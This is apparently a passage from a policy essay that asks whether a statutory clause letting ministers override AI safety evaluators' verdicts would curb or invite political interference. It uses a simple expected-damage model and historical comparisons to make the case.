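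Rules on timing look more promising. If the law required an evaluator to publish its verdict at the same time as it reported to the White House, the president could still dismiss the evaluator's head, but too late to change that verdict. However, the head might soften the verdict beforehand to avoid being dismissed.

### Would a written clause invite its own use?

A critic of the sample clause could argue that putting an override into law makes it respectable. A minister who sets aside a safety verdict now has to explain why anyone should be allowed to do so, but under the clause would only have to explain why the conditions apply. Every developer whose model failed could also apply for an override, and its lawyers would look for an ally whose urgent need could justify one. After three or four override orders, people might stop thinking of them as exceptional.

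Supporters can answer that governments intervene even without such a clause, and do it worse. The Canadian government tried to remove the central bank's governor, James Coyne, when it had no lawful way to overrule the bank. It later gained that power and had not used it by 2022. In June 2026 the American government restricted two companies' models with no published test for either. But these cases don't show that a clause would have changed anything. Later Canadian governments may have agreed with the central bank more often, and an American president with an override clause could still have preferred to ask privately.

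A minister's choice between an order and a private request depends on the political damage each would do. Suppose signing an order would do 8 units of damage, and a secret telephone call to the evaluator would do 10 if it became public. If the chance of that is only 10%, the call's expected damage is 1 unit. A minister who cares only about political damage will therefore make the call, whether or not the law contains an override clause.

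Now suppose that a contact log and job security for the evaluator's head raise the chance of exposure to 90%. The call now carries an expected loss of 9, so a minister loses less by issuing an order. A minister who would gain 12 from helping an ally signs the order, and one who would gain 5 from pleasing a donor does nothing. Without a clause, the minister with the ally would still make the call, because 12 is more than 9. The clause therefore makes little difference until informal control becomes risky.

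Neither AISI's directors nor the head of the American centre has a secure job, which counts against adding an override clause to either country's present arrangements. Staff who fear for their jobs will not record an awkward judgement in a log. With nothing to override, ministers could then point to the unused clause as proof that they respected the evaluator.
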